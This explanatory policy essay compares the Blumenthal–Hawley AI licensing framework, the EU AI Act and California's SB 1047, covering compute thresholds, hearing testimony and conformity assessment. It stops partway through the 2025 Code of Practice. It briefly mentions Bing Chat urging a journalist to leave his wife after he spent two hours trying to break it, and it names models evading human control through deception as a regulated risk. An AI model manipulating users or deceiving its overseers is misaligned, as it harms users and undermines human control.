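# How the 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley AI framework compares with the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047

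## Three attempts to regulate advanced AI, 2021 to 2024

The "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act", the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 1047 are three plans for regulating companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, published the framework in September 2023. It is one page long and mainly proposes requiring developers of the most capable models to get a license. The EU's law (the EU Act) is long and detailed, and grades its rules by risk, from bans to no duties. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. California's legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

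All three deal with general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Blumenthal and Hawley gave OpenAI's GPT-4 as their example.

### From the first EU draft to the California veto

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal was narrower than the final law and dealt with the uses of AI. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, gives the examples of software that screens job applicants, which would face strict obligations, and a spam filter, which would not. The proposal had no suitable category for a model that could do both jobs.

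The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and others complained about the gap in August 2021. That November, the Slovenian government, which then chaired the Council (the body where the member states' governments negotiate), suggested treating general-purpose AI separately. OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later, on 30 November 2022. The usual account, given by Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, is that its popularity surprised lawmakers. Uuk, who supplies the 2021 dates, thinks this is only part of the story. He works for the institute, which lobbied on this point, so he has some stake in the answer, but his dates are specific.

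The Council's position of December 2022 already had provisions on general-purpose AI, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a running record of the negotiations. On 14 June 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the Parliament adopted a text with fuller provisions, including layered duties for the models themselves. The EU therefore seems to have recognized the problem before ChatGPT, though it took it more seriously afterwards.

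The framework came out of hearings held by Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Their witnesses included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review*, 2023). AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, dates the document 7 September 2023 (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). The senators announced it the next day (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023).

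Seven weeks later, on 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14110. Among many other things, the order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of very large models.

The EU's negotiators reached a deal that December, after a final session that Gstrein and colleagues say lasted 36 hours. General-purpose AI was among the most disputed subjects. Gstrein and colleagues date the agreement to 8 December, while the Parliament dates it to 9 December.

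State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, the last of the three proposals, on 7 February 2024 (LegiScan, *CA SB1047*, 2024). While the bill went through committees, the European Parliament approved the EU AI Act in March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it in May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Commission, *AI Act enters into force*, 2024). The California Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

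### A page of principles, a law and a vetoed bill

The three texts differ in legal force, and this matters for nearly every comparison between them.

The framework is a statement of principles. Blumenthal called it "a blueprint for a path forward to achieve legislation" at a hearing on 12 September 2023. He invited criticism and hoped for legislation by the end of the year, according to the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. The framework never became a bill. Most of its sentences are recommendations worded as "Congress should" or "companies should be required to", so it placed no legal obligations on companies.

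The EU Act is a regulation, which under EU law binds companies directly in every member state without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. SB 1047's legal status falls between those of the EU Act and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. It is a complete statute, with definitions, deadlines and enforcement powers, and both houses of California's legislature voted for it, but it never took effect. CalMatters' bill-tracking page *SB 1047* (2024) lists its status as "Failed".

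The texts are hard to compare partly because they are not equally detailed. SB 1047 would have required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety plan for as long as the model was available, plus five years. The corresponding part of the framework, as published by Senator Blumenthal's office, would require developers to maintain "risk management" programs. The senators set no size at which a model becomes "sophisticated", no penalties and no timetable. It would be a mistake to read these omissions as decisions, because the senators may have had views on all of these points that they did not include. A critic who fills in a missing rule is therefore criticizing something the senators did not propose.

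The framework also never went through negotiation. SB 1047 changed during its negotiation. Kohler (2024) notes in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that earlier drafts would have created a new state division to oversee developers, and that late amendments gave the division's enforcement role to the attorney general. The EU AI Act was negotiated for three years. If the framework looks cleaner than the other two, the lack of negotiation is probably part of the reason.

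Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that opposed SB 1047. Opponents predicted that the bill would hamper innovation, while supporters predicted that it would reduce the risk of disaster. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody can check either prediction. No court ever had to decide what "reasonable care" means for a company training a very large model, and no agency ever granted or refused a license under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

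Of the three plans, only the EU AI Act has been applied, and only briefly. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but Uuk points out that the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment adopted that summer moved most of them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as machinery, moved to 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. As of December 2026, the rules for models have been enforceable for about four months and the high-risk rules have not begun to apply, so the three plans have to be compared mostly on their designs.

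### Licenses, liability, models and uses

Those designs differ along a few lines that are older than AI.

A license gives permission to do something, while a registration only tells the authority that something exists. A new driver must pass a test to get a license, and driving without one is an offense. When new parents register a birth, the clerk records the names and the date without assessing whether they will be good parents.

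Blumenthal and Hawley's framework says companies "should be required to register" with an oversight body, but it also calls for "licensing requirements", including testing before release. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) interpreted this as a true license, meaning that only companies holding one could work on models like GPT-4. That is the natural reading, since the passage is headed "Establish a Licensing Regime", though a bill would have had to settle the question.

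A government also has to choose whether to regulate before harm occurs, after it, or both. For example, a health inspector checks a restaurant's refrigerators before anyone falls ill, while a customer who gets food poisoning can sue afterwards. Inspections burden careful restaurants as well as careless ones. Lawsuits avoid that burden, but they come after the customer is ill, and they are worth little if he cannot prove which meal caused the illness or if the restaurant has no money. Most legal systems use both tools for restaurants, and the framework and SB 1047 likewise combine duties before harm with legal action after it. The EU Act consists mainly of duties that apply beforehand.

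Lawmakers must also decide whether rules apply to a model when a company develops it, or to a use, such as sorting job applications, regardless of which model does the sorting. Similarly, a safety standard for kitchen knives binds the manufacturer, while a ban on knives in aircraft cabins binds the passenger.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal covered uses of AI, and the final EU AI Act covers both uses and models. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework also covers both, with GPT-4 as its example of a model and facial recognition as its example of a use. Wiener's SB 1047 covered only models. Governor Newsom objected to this in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), because the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting.

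### Training compute and Executive Order 14110

The EU AI Act and SB 1047 both rely on training compute to identify which models they regulate. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, whereas a computer's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. The two are easy to mix up because "FLOPS" often stands for operations per second. Even CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, wrongly glosses the legal thresholds as "per second". Training compute measures the size of the training effort, and danger only indirectly.

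Two numbers come up again and again, 10^25 and 10^26. Written out, they are:

```
10^25 =  10,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000
10^26 = 100,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000
```

The EU's threshold is the lower of the two by a factor of ten. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so falls under the strictest model rules, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also decide on its own to apply those rules to a smaller model.

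The higher number comes from Executive Order 14110. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as broadly capable models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and are, or could easily become, very good at seriously dangerous tasks (Federal Register, 2023). Its examples are helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

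Companies had to report three kinds of information:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process
- who held the model's weights (the learned parameters, which are enough to run a copy) and how they guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave

Until the department wrote its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower.

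The order had a separate threshold for computing clusters, and this one really was a rate: 10^20 operations per second. The two figures fit together in a useful way. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running flat out, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach 10^26 operations. It would pass the EU's 10^25 in about 28 hours. (Real clusters do not run at their theoretical maximum, so real training takes longer.)

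The reporting provisions were much closer to registration than to licensing. A company had to tell the government about its model and its test results, but it did not have to wait for approval, and the provisions gave the Commerce Department no power to refuse. The American threshold was also ten times the European one, so a developer that used 5 × 10^25 operations would have been at five times the European threshold but only half the American one.

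Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, and reported the revocation to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025). In a further order that month (Federal Register, 2025), he told his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Legislators had already drawn on its threshold by then. Kohler notes that SB 1047 adapted its computing thresholds from Biden's order, and CSIS traces the high thresholds in later US bills to the same source.

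## The case for licensing developers in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework

The framework has five pillars:

- a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body
- liability for AI companies whose systems cause harm
- export controls and sanctions to keep advanced AI from adversary nations
- transparency about AI models
- protections for consumers and children

The framework lists licensing first, as did the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2023) in its launch announcement.

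### Who would need a license, and on what conditions

The five-sentence licensing section of the framework, published by Senator Blumenthal's office, would require companies to register with an oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" such as GPT-4 or "models used in high-risk situations" such as facial recognition.

A company can tell whether it belongs to the first group by looking at its own model, provided "sophisticated" has been defined. To tell whether it belongs to the second, it also has to know how its customers use the model. Suppose a company builds software that sorts holiday photos by face, and a police department buys a copy to look for suspects. Under the senators' wording, the photo company seems to have the duty to register, even though it may not know about the police use. Elsewhere in the framework, the senators give separate duties to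 companies that deploy AI, but they do not explain how the distinction between developers and deployers applies to registration.

The second sentence has the conditions. To get a license, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain four programs. The senators name the programs without defining them, so these are only the usual meanings:

- Risk management means working out what could go wrong with a model, how likely and how bad it would be, and what to do about it.
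- Pre-deployment testing means trying the model out before customers get it, for example to see whether it will help someone make a weapon.
- Data governance means keeping track of the data that went into the model, where they came from and whether the company had a right to use them.
- Adverse incident reporting means telling the authority when something goes wrong after release.

All of these are things a company does, not standards that a model has to meet. A developer could test a model, find that it gives good instructions for making nerve gas, record this carefully and release the model anyway, and it would still have maintained a testing program. A regulator would presumably object that the company's risk management was poor, but the senators gave regulators no definition of "safe enough" to apply. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, raised a similar point in its response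 to the framework, saying that somebody has to define safety, responsibility and harm before anyone can license AI companies properly.

In the remaining sentences the senators describe the oversight body, including its power to audit "companies seeking licenses".

### The argument for permission in advance

At the hearing on 12 September 2023, Blumenthal answered colleagues who thought existing law was enough. He said that the country already has laws on airline and drug safety, and that nobody sees these as a reason not to regulate medical devices or cars (official transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2025).

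This shows that old laws can leave gaps, though not that a license is the right way to fill them. Blumenthal came closer to an argument for licensing at an earlier hearing, on 25 July. Seven leading AI companies had just made voluntary commitments to the White House, including on security testing. In the record of that hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal praises the commitments but calls them "unspecific and unenforceable". He wanted outsiders to test and audit the models, preferably a new agency with "real enforcement power". If testing is a condition of a license, a company that skips the tests can lose its license as well as its reputation.

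Both senators also cited social media as a warning. Hawley said that Congress had "outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world", and that the result was close to an unmitigated disaster. Blumenthal feared that AI would be even harder to contain once it had spread. They mostly objected that Congress had waited until the companies were huge and their products were everywhere, which made any rule hard to impose. Licensing would have the government make its decision near the start of that growth.

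The clearest statement of the case for licensing came from Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, during an argument with Hawley over the minimum age for the company's chatbot, Bing Chat. Hawley wanted Smith to raise it from 13, and brought up an article by a New York Times writer whom the chatbot had urged to leave his wife. Smith replied that the writer had spent two hours trying to break the system, and that Microsoft had fixed the problem the next day. Hawley said this was what worried him, because the company would be learning from failures that happened to children. Smith answered that he was not asking for trust and said, "That's why you have a licensing obligation," but Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

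Smith's answer is a good argument for regulating Microsoft. Even a company that repairs faults within a day does so only after a fault has reached somebody, and until then the public has only the company's word that the product is ready. Licensing would require some of the checking to happen before release and give part of it to people who are not selling the product. But not all of the checking can happen that early. In his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith (2023) conceded that developers can often find the limits of what such a model can do only in practice, for instance by releasing it to some users under controlled conditions. A sensible license would therefore presumably include incident reporting as well as testing.

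### Microsoft's version of a license

Smith called the framework "a strong and positive step" and licensing "indispensable" in some high-risk cases. He also presented his own plan, which is more detailed than the senators' and differs from it in some respects.

Smith divided AI into three layers. The top layer is applications, such as ChatGPT. He thought existing law was mostly enough for these. For example, a bank may not discriminate against mortgage applicants, whether or not it uses AI to assess them. The middle layer is the models. He thought most models do one narrow job and need no new law, but that developers of the few "highly capable" ones should need a license. The bottom layer is the data centers that run those models, and he wanted their operators to need a license too.

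A licensed developer might have to notify the regulator before a large training run, check the model for dangerous capabilities, let inside and outside experts test it, and pass several checkpoints before release. Smith also hoped that countries would recognize each other's approvals. He compared this to aviation, where an aircraft can fly from Brussels to New York without being refitted.

The senators did not propose licensing data centers or requiring notice of training runs. They did want to cover facial recognition, which under Smith's written plan seems to be a narrow model that existing law can handle. At the hearing, though, he asked for licenses for high-risk uses as well as for advanced models, so his position on facial recognition is not entirely clear.

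Microsoft had an interest in the outcome. Smith proposed requiring developers of highly capable models to use licensed data centers, and Microsoft rents out data centers. Large companies can also afford the lawyers and testers that a license requires, while a startup may not be able to. When GeekWire raised this with Smith after the hearing, he agreed it was a serious concern and said that a regime open to only a few companies "would be a huge step backwards". This is a reason not to treat the industry's support as neutral, though it doesn't make Smith's arguments wrong.

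On one point, Smith endorsed something the senators had not clearly proposed. He wrote that they had recognized the need for "safety brakes", a phrase that does appear in their framework. He meant a way for people to switch off AI that controls a power grid or directs traffic when it misbehaves, much as an elevator brake catches the car if the cable fails. The senators used the phrase in their consumer pillar, for telling people when AI is making decisions about them and letting them ask for a human review. They wrote "including" before these two examples, so a shutdown switch could fit under the same heading, but they did not mention one.

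### Nvidia's cautions and the export controls

William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, accepted licensing in principle, but mainly for uses of AI. In his written statement, *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (Dally, 2023), he pointed out that society already licenses people to drive, fly and practice medicine, and said that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements as well". He softened this to "could be" when he spoke, and added "when necessary". He judged uses by the harm a model's mistake can do, which ranges from killing a patient if the model chooses medical procedures to leaving people a bit cold if it runs a building's heating.

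Dally was much more doubtful about licensing the creation of models. He told the senators that the parameters of even a very large model fit on a big USB drive, and that a developer can train one in a data center anywhere in the world. If people can't create models in the United States, he argued, they will create them elsewhere. Regulators could therefore control deployment effectively, but not development. He also dismissed as science fiction the fear that AI will escape human control, which is one of the main reasons for regulating development. Blumenthal replied that "science fiction has a way of coming true".

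The framework's third pillar partly addresses the problem of AI moving abroad. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted Congress to use export controls, sanctions and other legal restrictions to limit transfers of advanced models, chips and related equipment to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that grossly violate human rights. Blumenthal compared this to nuclear nonproliferation, where the government restricts "chokepoint" technologies, and he wanted to stop foreign buyers from getting around the controls by renting computing power from cloud companies. Dally said that no chokepoint exists for AI because customers who can't buy American chips will buy others, programmers will write their software for those chips, and the technical lead will follow. When Hawley asked how the country could keep its lead, Dally (2023) wrote in *Questions for the Record* that markets worldwide should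 be open to American firms. His company sells the chips, so he has a commercial interest in open markets, although his argument about software does not depend on who makes it.

### Hartzog's warning about half measures

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought the greater danger was that Congress would do too little. He warned against "half measures", and Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked what that meant for something as widespread as AI. Hartzog answered later in the hearing that half measures are necessary but not sufficient. He said they give the impression that lawmakers have dealt with the problem, but don't change the business model that caused it.

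In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hartzog (2023) discussed four responses to AI: transparency, reducing bias, ethical principles, and giving individuals control over their data. His main example was facial recognition. He argued that lawmakers and companies responded to it with all four, while firms went on collecting enormous numbers of faces from the internet. Removing bias may even make the technology more harmful in one respect, since a system that recognizes everybody equally well is a better tool for surveillance.

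Hartzog saw licensing as one solution because it makes a company prove itself "as a prerequisite to market entry". At present a company can release a product and leave others to show that it is harmful. Under what he called a "justification-first approach", the company would have to show before release that the product would not be harmful. He did not think licensing was enough on its own, and also wanted strong liability rules and legal duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality toward the people whom AI systems affect, like those a lawyer owes a client.

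Hartzog praised the senators for bringing several tools to the problem, but his argument raises two difficulties for the framework. He listed audits, assessments and certifications among the procedures that companies turn into "box-checking", and the four license conditions look similar. If a developer can get a license by producing the right paperwork, the license is a half measure. He also thought that some systems should not exist. He would ban emotion recognition and biometric surveillance in public places, and he has argued that facial surveillance can never be safe. Blumenthal and Hawley used facial recognition as an example of a technology to license, which assumes that a company could use it acceptably.

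### A register or a permit

Whether the license would be a half measure in Hartzog's sense depends largely on whether the oversight body could refuse to grant one. The senators' one-page framework does not settle this, so it could lead to two quite different laws.

The lighter version is a register. Suppose a company finishes training a model in March. It sends the oversight body a description of the model, confirms that it runs the four programs, and releases the model in April. The body can audit the company and, if Congress provides penalties, punish it for a false statement or a missing program, but it cannot block the release. The law firm Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) describes the pillar as a duty to register with an oversight body.

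Under a true permit, the same company applies in March and waits while the oversight body examines the four programs and perhaps the test results. If the company releases the model before the body decides, it breaks the law. If the body refuses the permit, the company has to fix the problem or give up on the release.

The pillar's text, like its heading, suggests that developers would need a license. Giving a body the power to audit "companies seeking licenses" makes little sense unless companies have to seek them. *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office that June, had already proposed that anyone working on generative AI models should have to "obtain a license". Supporters read the framework the same way. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that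 wanted Congress to pass the framework, explains that companies "would have to apply for and receive a license". Still, a drafter who preferred a register could cite the word "register" in the pillar's first sentence.

Requiring a license would still leave most of the design undecided. At the hearing, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Smith, "Who is the licensed entity?" He wanted to know whether a company would need the license to train a model, to sell access to it, or to use it in a product. Smith said the answer might vary, but that the license should mostly be for deployment. If Microsoft wanted to put one of OpenAI's GPT models into Office, the model would need a license before OpenAI could offer it, but Microsoft would not need a separate one for Office.

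Smith made two comparisons that day that imply different laws. He compared the license to a driver's license, which belongs to a person, who can then drive any ordinary car. Under that approach, a company would qualify once and could then release model after model. He also compared it to the certificate that Boeing needs from the Federal Aviation Administration before it can sell a new plane. That certificate belongs to the design, so an AI company would have to go back for each new model, and someone would have to decide how large an update makes a model new. The senators' wording leans toward licensing the company, since it describes companies seeking licenses and maintaining programs, but the Center for AI Policy wrote of licenses for models.

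It is also unclear when a company would need the license. WIRED reads the framework as requiring one before a company starts developing a model, and Quartz (2023) seems to agree. In Smith's version, a company would need one only before release, though it might have to tell the authority when training begins and ends. The condition about pre-deployment testing fits either reading, because a regulator can review test results only once a model exists but could check much earlier that a company has a testing program.

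The senators also did not list grounds for refusal, set a deadline for a decision or provide for an appeal. A company missing one of the four programs could presumably be refused, since the license depends on having them all. It is less clear what should happen if a company has four good programs but the examiners consider its model dangerous.

The word "sophisticated" may be the hardest to turn into law. Ossoff asked whether a license should apply to the most powerful models at a given moment or to every model above a fixed level of capability. The first rule would stop covering GPT-4 as better models appeared, while the second would require more and more developers to get a license as the technology spread. Smith called this one of the critical questions and raised a harder case, an academic with a cheap, open model that does only four things well, one of which could help someone create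 a dangerous virus. That model is neither general-purpose nor, in most respects, sophisticated. Dally would have drawn the line in a different place from the senators, who had given GPT-4 as their example, because he used "frontier" for future models far beyond the ChatGPT of 2023.

The Center for AI Policy thought a bill would need specific thresholds, which the oversight body could adjust as developers learned to get more capability from the same amount of computing. It also suggested a short form for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, so that the developer of a fraud detector, for example, could get quick approval. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana doubted that Congress could write such a bill yet. He preferred "baby steps", beginning with his own bill to let consumers know when a robot had generated what they were looking at and who owned the robot.

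## The case for graded product rules in the EU AI Act

A company can make toys in the European Union without a license, but the toys have to meet safety requirements. Lawmakers state these requirements in general terms, and companies usually meet them by following a technical standard. The company checks the toy or pays a laboratory to check it, signs a declaration and prints the letters CE on the box. It can then sell the toy in every member state. If the toy turns out to be dangerous, inspectors can order it off the shelves.

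The EU AI Act applies this method to AI. The EU's lawmakers started from a product on sale and what its buyers will use it for, whereas Blumenthal and Hawley started mainly from the company that wants to develop a powerful model. The EU's lawmakers later added rules for the models themselves, which work differently from the product rules.

### Why the EU chose product law

The first reason the European Parliament and the Council give in the Act's preamble is the single market. Some member states had started to consider their own AI rules, so a company selling exam-grading software in all 27 countries might have had to follow 27 laws. Under the Act, a member state can't add restrictions on AI systems unless the Act allows them. It does allow national laws that protect workers better, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)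 shows.

The lawmakers also wanted the rules to fit the "intensity and scope of the risks", and they define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. On this view, most AI carries little risk. While preparing its proposal, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

They also wanted to protect fundamental rights, including privacy, non-discrimination and the right to a fair trial. This is the most unusual part of the plan. It is much harder to test whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly than whether a toy contains too much lead, partly because people disagree about what fairness is. According to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, regulators elsewhere mostly responded to such problems with ethics guidelines and recommendations. The EU had tried that too, and in 2019 an expert group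 appointed by the Commission published seven nonbinding principles, such as transparency and human oversight. The Act turns several of them into requirements that an inspector can check.

### Four tiers for AI systems

The top tier consists of practices that the Act bans. There were originally eight, including manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm, scoring citizens on their social behavior, and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. The Act also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet, a practice that was Hartzog's main complaint about the technology.

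Hartzog also wanted to ban emotion recognition, and the EU partly did. Companies may not sell or use it for workplaces or schools, except for medical or safety reasons. EU lawmakers doubted the science, since people in different cultures show emotions differently, and worried about the power employers and teachers have over the people they would be watching.

Police use of live facial recognition in public places is also on the list, but with exceptions. Police may use it to look for certain crime victims and missing persons, to prevent a terrorist attack or another threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes specified in the Act. The country must have passed a law permitting this, and a court or independent authority must authorize each use. In an emergency, police can start without authorization and apply for it within 24 hours.

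The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans. One covers AI that makes realistic sexual or nude images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A company breaks these rules if it sells a system for that purpose, or if its ordinary image generator foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and the company has no reasonable safeguards, such as filters.

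The second tier, high-risk systems, contains most of the Act's detailed rules. A system can get into it in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check under EU law, or be such a product itself. Software that diagnoses disease is a likely example. Otherwise, it may serve one of the sensitive uses that the Act lists under eight headings:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
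- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential services, including credit
- law enforcement
- migration
- the administration of justice

The third tier covers systems subject to transparency rules, such as deepfake generators and chatbots, whose users must be told they are talking to a machine. The last tier covers everything else, including spam filters, and carries no obligations. The tiers can overlap, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants could be subject to both high-risk and transparency rules.

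The EU AI Act regulates facial recognition according to how it is used, while the Blumenthal–Hawley framework simply gives it as an example of technology to license. Under the Act, scraping facial images for a database is illegal, identifying people from a distance is at least high-risk, and unlocking a phone with your own face is neither illegal nor high-risk.

The Act also covers the case of the photo company in the previous section, whose holiday-photo software a police department uses to find suspects. Classification starts from the purpose stated by the provider (the company that sells the system under its own name), according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. If the police change that purpose in a way that makes the software a high-risk system, they take over the provider's duties. The photo company must then help them with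 documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

### A hiring tool from design to sale

Software that reads job applications and ranks the applicants counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission gives a similar example, a tool that checks applicants' backgrounds and labels each applicant low, medium or high risk.

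The company may hope to use an exception for systems that don't materially influence decisions. The exception would probably apply if its software only spotted duplicate applications or sorted documents by type. Ranking applicants is different because it affects who gets an interview. Having a recruiter make the final choice doesn't help either. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk tier.

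The company starts with risk management, which under the Act has to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using a ranking designed for warehouse jobs to choose managers. The company also has to keep its risk assessment up to date.

The company must also look for biases in its training data and correct them. If it trained the tool on ten years of hiring decisions by employers who preferred men, the tool may have learned to prefer men too. To find out whether the tool marks down applicants from an ethnic minority, the company may need to know who belongs to one, but EU data protection law restricts the use of that information. The Act therefore lets the company use sensitive data to find and correct bias if other data, such as synthetic data, would not work. The company must limit access to the sensitive data, may not pass them on, and must delete them once it has fixed the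 bias.

The company also writes technical documentation that describes the tool and shows how it meets each requirement. It designs the tool to keep logs, so that people can later trace what happened, and writes instructions for the employers who will use it. Smaller companies can use a simplified form for the documentation.

Human oversight is a matter of design as well as staffing. The recruiter has to be able to understand what the tool can and can't do, notice when something looks wrong, and ignore the ranking. A screen that showed only a list of names with a button marked "reject the rest" would make this difficult. (A recruiter with 500 applications and an hour to read them may follow the ranking anyway, however good the screen is.)

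Now the company can carry out the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements. For a hiring tool it does this itself. In the copy of the legal text in DATUREX's *Annex VI*, the procedure comes down to three checks:

1. The company verifies that its quality management system, meaning its internal procedures and who is responsible for them, meets the Act's standards.
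2. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation.

If the tool meets the requirements, the company signs a declaration, adds the CE marking, registers the tool in an EU database and starts selling. It doesn't need an official's approval first. It must keep monitoring the tool, though, and repeat the assessment if it later modifies the tool substantially. Changes that the tool makes by learning from new data don't count as substantial modifications if the company planned and documented them at the first assessment.

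### When an outside body must check

The same self-assessment applies to seven of the eight sensitive areas. For the eighth, biometrics, the European Commission's *Article 43* lets a company that has fully applied the official technical standards choose between assessing itself and hiring a notified body, an independent organization with official authority to test products. If the company hasn't fully applied the standards, or if none exist, it must use a notified body. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public authority carries out any outside assessment the rule calls for, instead of a notified body.

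For AI in products such as medical devices, the manufacturer follows the procedure that the law on those products already requires and adds the AI requirements to it. The procedure involves an outside body for some products. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council clarified that a manufacturer that could check its own product by following standards keeps that option even if the product contains high-risk AI, as long as it also follows standards covering the AI requirements.

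Self-assessment is the easiest part of the design to criticize, because the company that checks the hiring tool is the one that wants to sell it. Hartzog's warning about "box-checking" applies here at least as much as to the four programs in the senators' license, since a company could write excellent documentation for a poor bias test. But self-assessment is probably also the hardest part to replace, because an outside check of every hiring tool, exam grader and credit scorer would need a great many qualified assessors. The lawmakers seem to have had this in mind. They let the Commission extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but told it to consider both how well self-assessment works and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

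### Separate duties for general-purpose models

None of this fits a general-purpose model very well, and critics noticed this gap in the 2021 proposal. The final Act therefore gives model developers duties that don't depend on how their models are used.

The basic duties are in European Commission's *Article 53*. A developer must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested it, and give this to the authorities on request
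- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including when copyright owners have reserved their rights
- publish a summary of the content it used for training

The second duty connects the two parts of the Act. If the company in Milan built its hiring tool on another developer's model, it still has to document the tool's risks, which it can hardly do without information about that model. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. They still have to meet the copyright duty and publish the summary.

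The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model above the 10^25 threshold. Open-source developers are not exempt from these duties. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that safeguards are harder to put in place once anyone can download a model, so a developer may have to assess and reduce the risks before releasing it.

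Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce their systemic risks. The Commission's examples are models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and models that act autonomously and are hard to control. Developers must also record and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. A thief who copied the parameters could run the model without the developer's safeguards.

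They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. Since companies book computing power well in advance, they will often know before training has finished. This requirement is close to Microsoft president Brad Smith's 2023 suggestion that developers give notice of large training runs. However, a developer that has sent the notice can continue training and doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model.

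### The 2025 Code of Practice

The instruction to "assess and mitigate" risks leaves unclear which risks a developer must look for, how hard it must look, and how much risk can remain. Lawmakers left most of these details to a code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society groups and others. The final version appeared in July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline.

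The Code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and the one on safety and security is only for developers of models with systemic risk. The transparency chapter includes a form for the technical documentation. The safety chapter is much longer and amounts to a procedure:

1. The developer writes a safety framework, its plan for finding and handling severe risks.
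2. It identifies the risks of a particular model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model and compares the results with levels of risk that it defined in its framework.
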